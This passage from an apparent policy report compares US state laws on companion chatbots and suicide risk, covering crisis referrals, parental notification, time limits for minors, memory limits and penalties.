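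SB 243 has no provision for users to opt out of referrals. But it doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation, switch models or alert anyone, and users can ignore the referral. The duty to refer begins when "the user" expresses suicidal thoughts, so it arguably doesn't apply when a novelist's character does. It is less clear whether the ban on "suicide" content covers fiction, because the law neither defines the term nor exempts fiction.

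| Law | Applies from | Main requirement | Choice it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, article 47 | In force | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral | The user can ignore the referral |
| California SB 243 | In force | Crisis referral and a published protocol | The user can ignore the referral and keep talking |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | A link to 988, then further help based on clinical practice | Under-25s may get a youth line instead |
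| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Referral, and measures against content on how to self-harm | Fiction without instructions appears possible |
| New York S. 9051-B | January 2027 | No "unsafe" companion features for minors | Adults can have the features after an age check |
| California SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Crisis protocol and usage limits for minors | Parents can change the limits; children can't |

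The first row comes from the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), which applies to users of any age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes Washington's law as more prescriptive than those of California and Oregon. People can sue under all three laws.

Legislators in Oregon and Washington narrowed their chatbot bills in ways that help users. An earlier draft of Oregon's bill, *A-Eng. SB 1546*, would have made chatbots repeat the 988 referral until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts, which could have annoyed users into hiding them. Under the final text, operators must instead use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what to do next. Washington's original bill would have barred content "encouraging or describing self-harm", which might have included many novels. The final law requires reasonable measures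 against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

The newer laws for minors go much further. California's SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is less strict. If a threat is credible and imminent, the operator must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. It may provide only the helpline even if a parent is linked. If it later learns that the child has seriously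 self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

SB 1119 also requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified about risks, and to tell the child when they send a notification. Operators must not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. So the 14-year-old would know in advance that a parent might be notified, but he couldn't stop the notification.

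Other parts of the law may work less well for him. By default, a child may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The law makes no exception for a child in crisis, so the limit could end a conversation that was keeping him safe. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, so an adult would face the same time limits until the operator knew they weren't a child.

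On a plain reading, SB 1119 also appears to leave California with neither break reminders nor the new limits for the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's requirement to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Most Californian laws take effect the following January, but the new limits start in July 2027.

A New York law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars companion chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response. It isn't clear whether a chatbot could lawfully ask "Are you thinking about suicide?" after the boy hinted at it, although the state's separate duty to detect and address suicidal thoughts still applies. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior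 begins".

The same law stops chatbots from using what a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This protects privacy, but a disabled teenager might have to explain their condition every day, and a chatbot might have to disregard last week's warning signs. SB 1119 avoids the second problem because its memory limits exempt information needed for the child's safety. New York also voids contract terms that waive liability under its law, so a company can't use a consent form to avoid liability.

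The penalties mostly push companies towards intervening. Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can recover at least $1,000 per violation, and public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation of SB 1119. Neither law sets a penalty for false alarms as such. From July 2027, operators must also tell California each year how many crisis referrals they issued. They don't have to report how many were mistaken or how many users contacted the crisis service.
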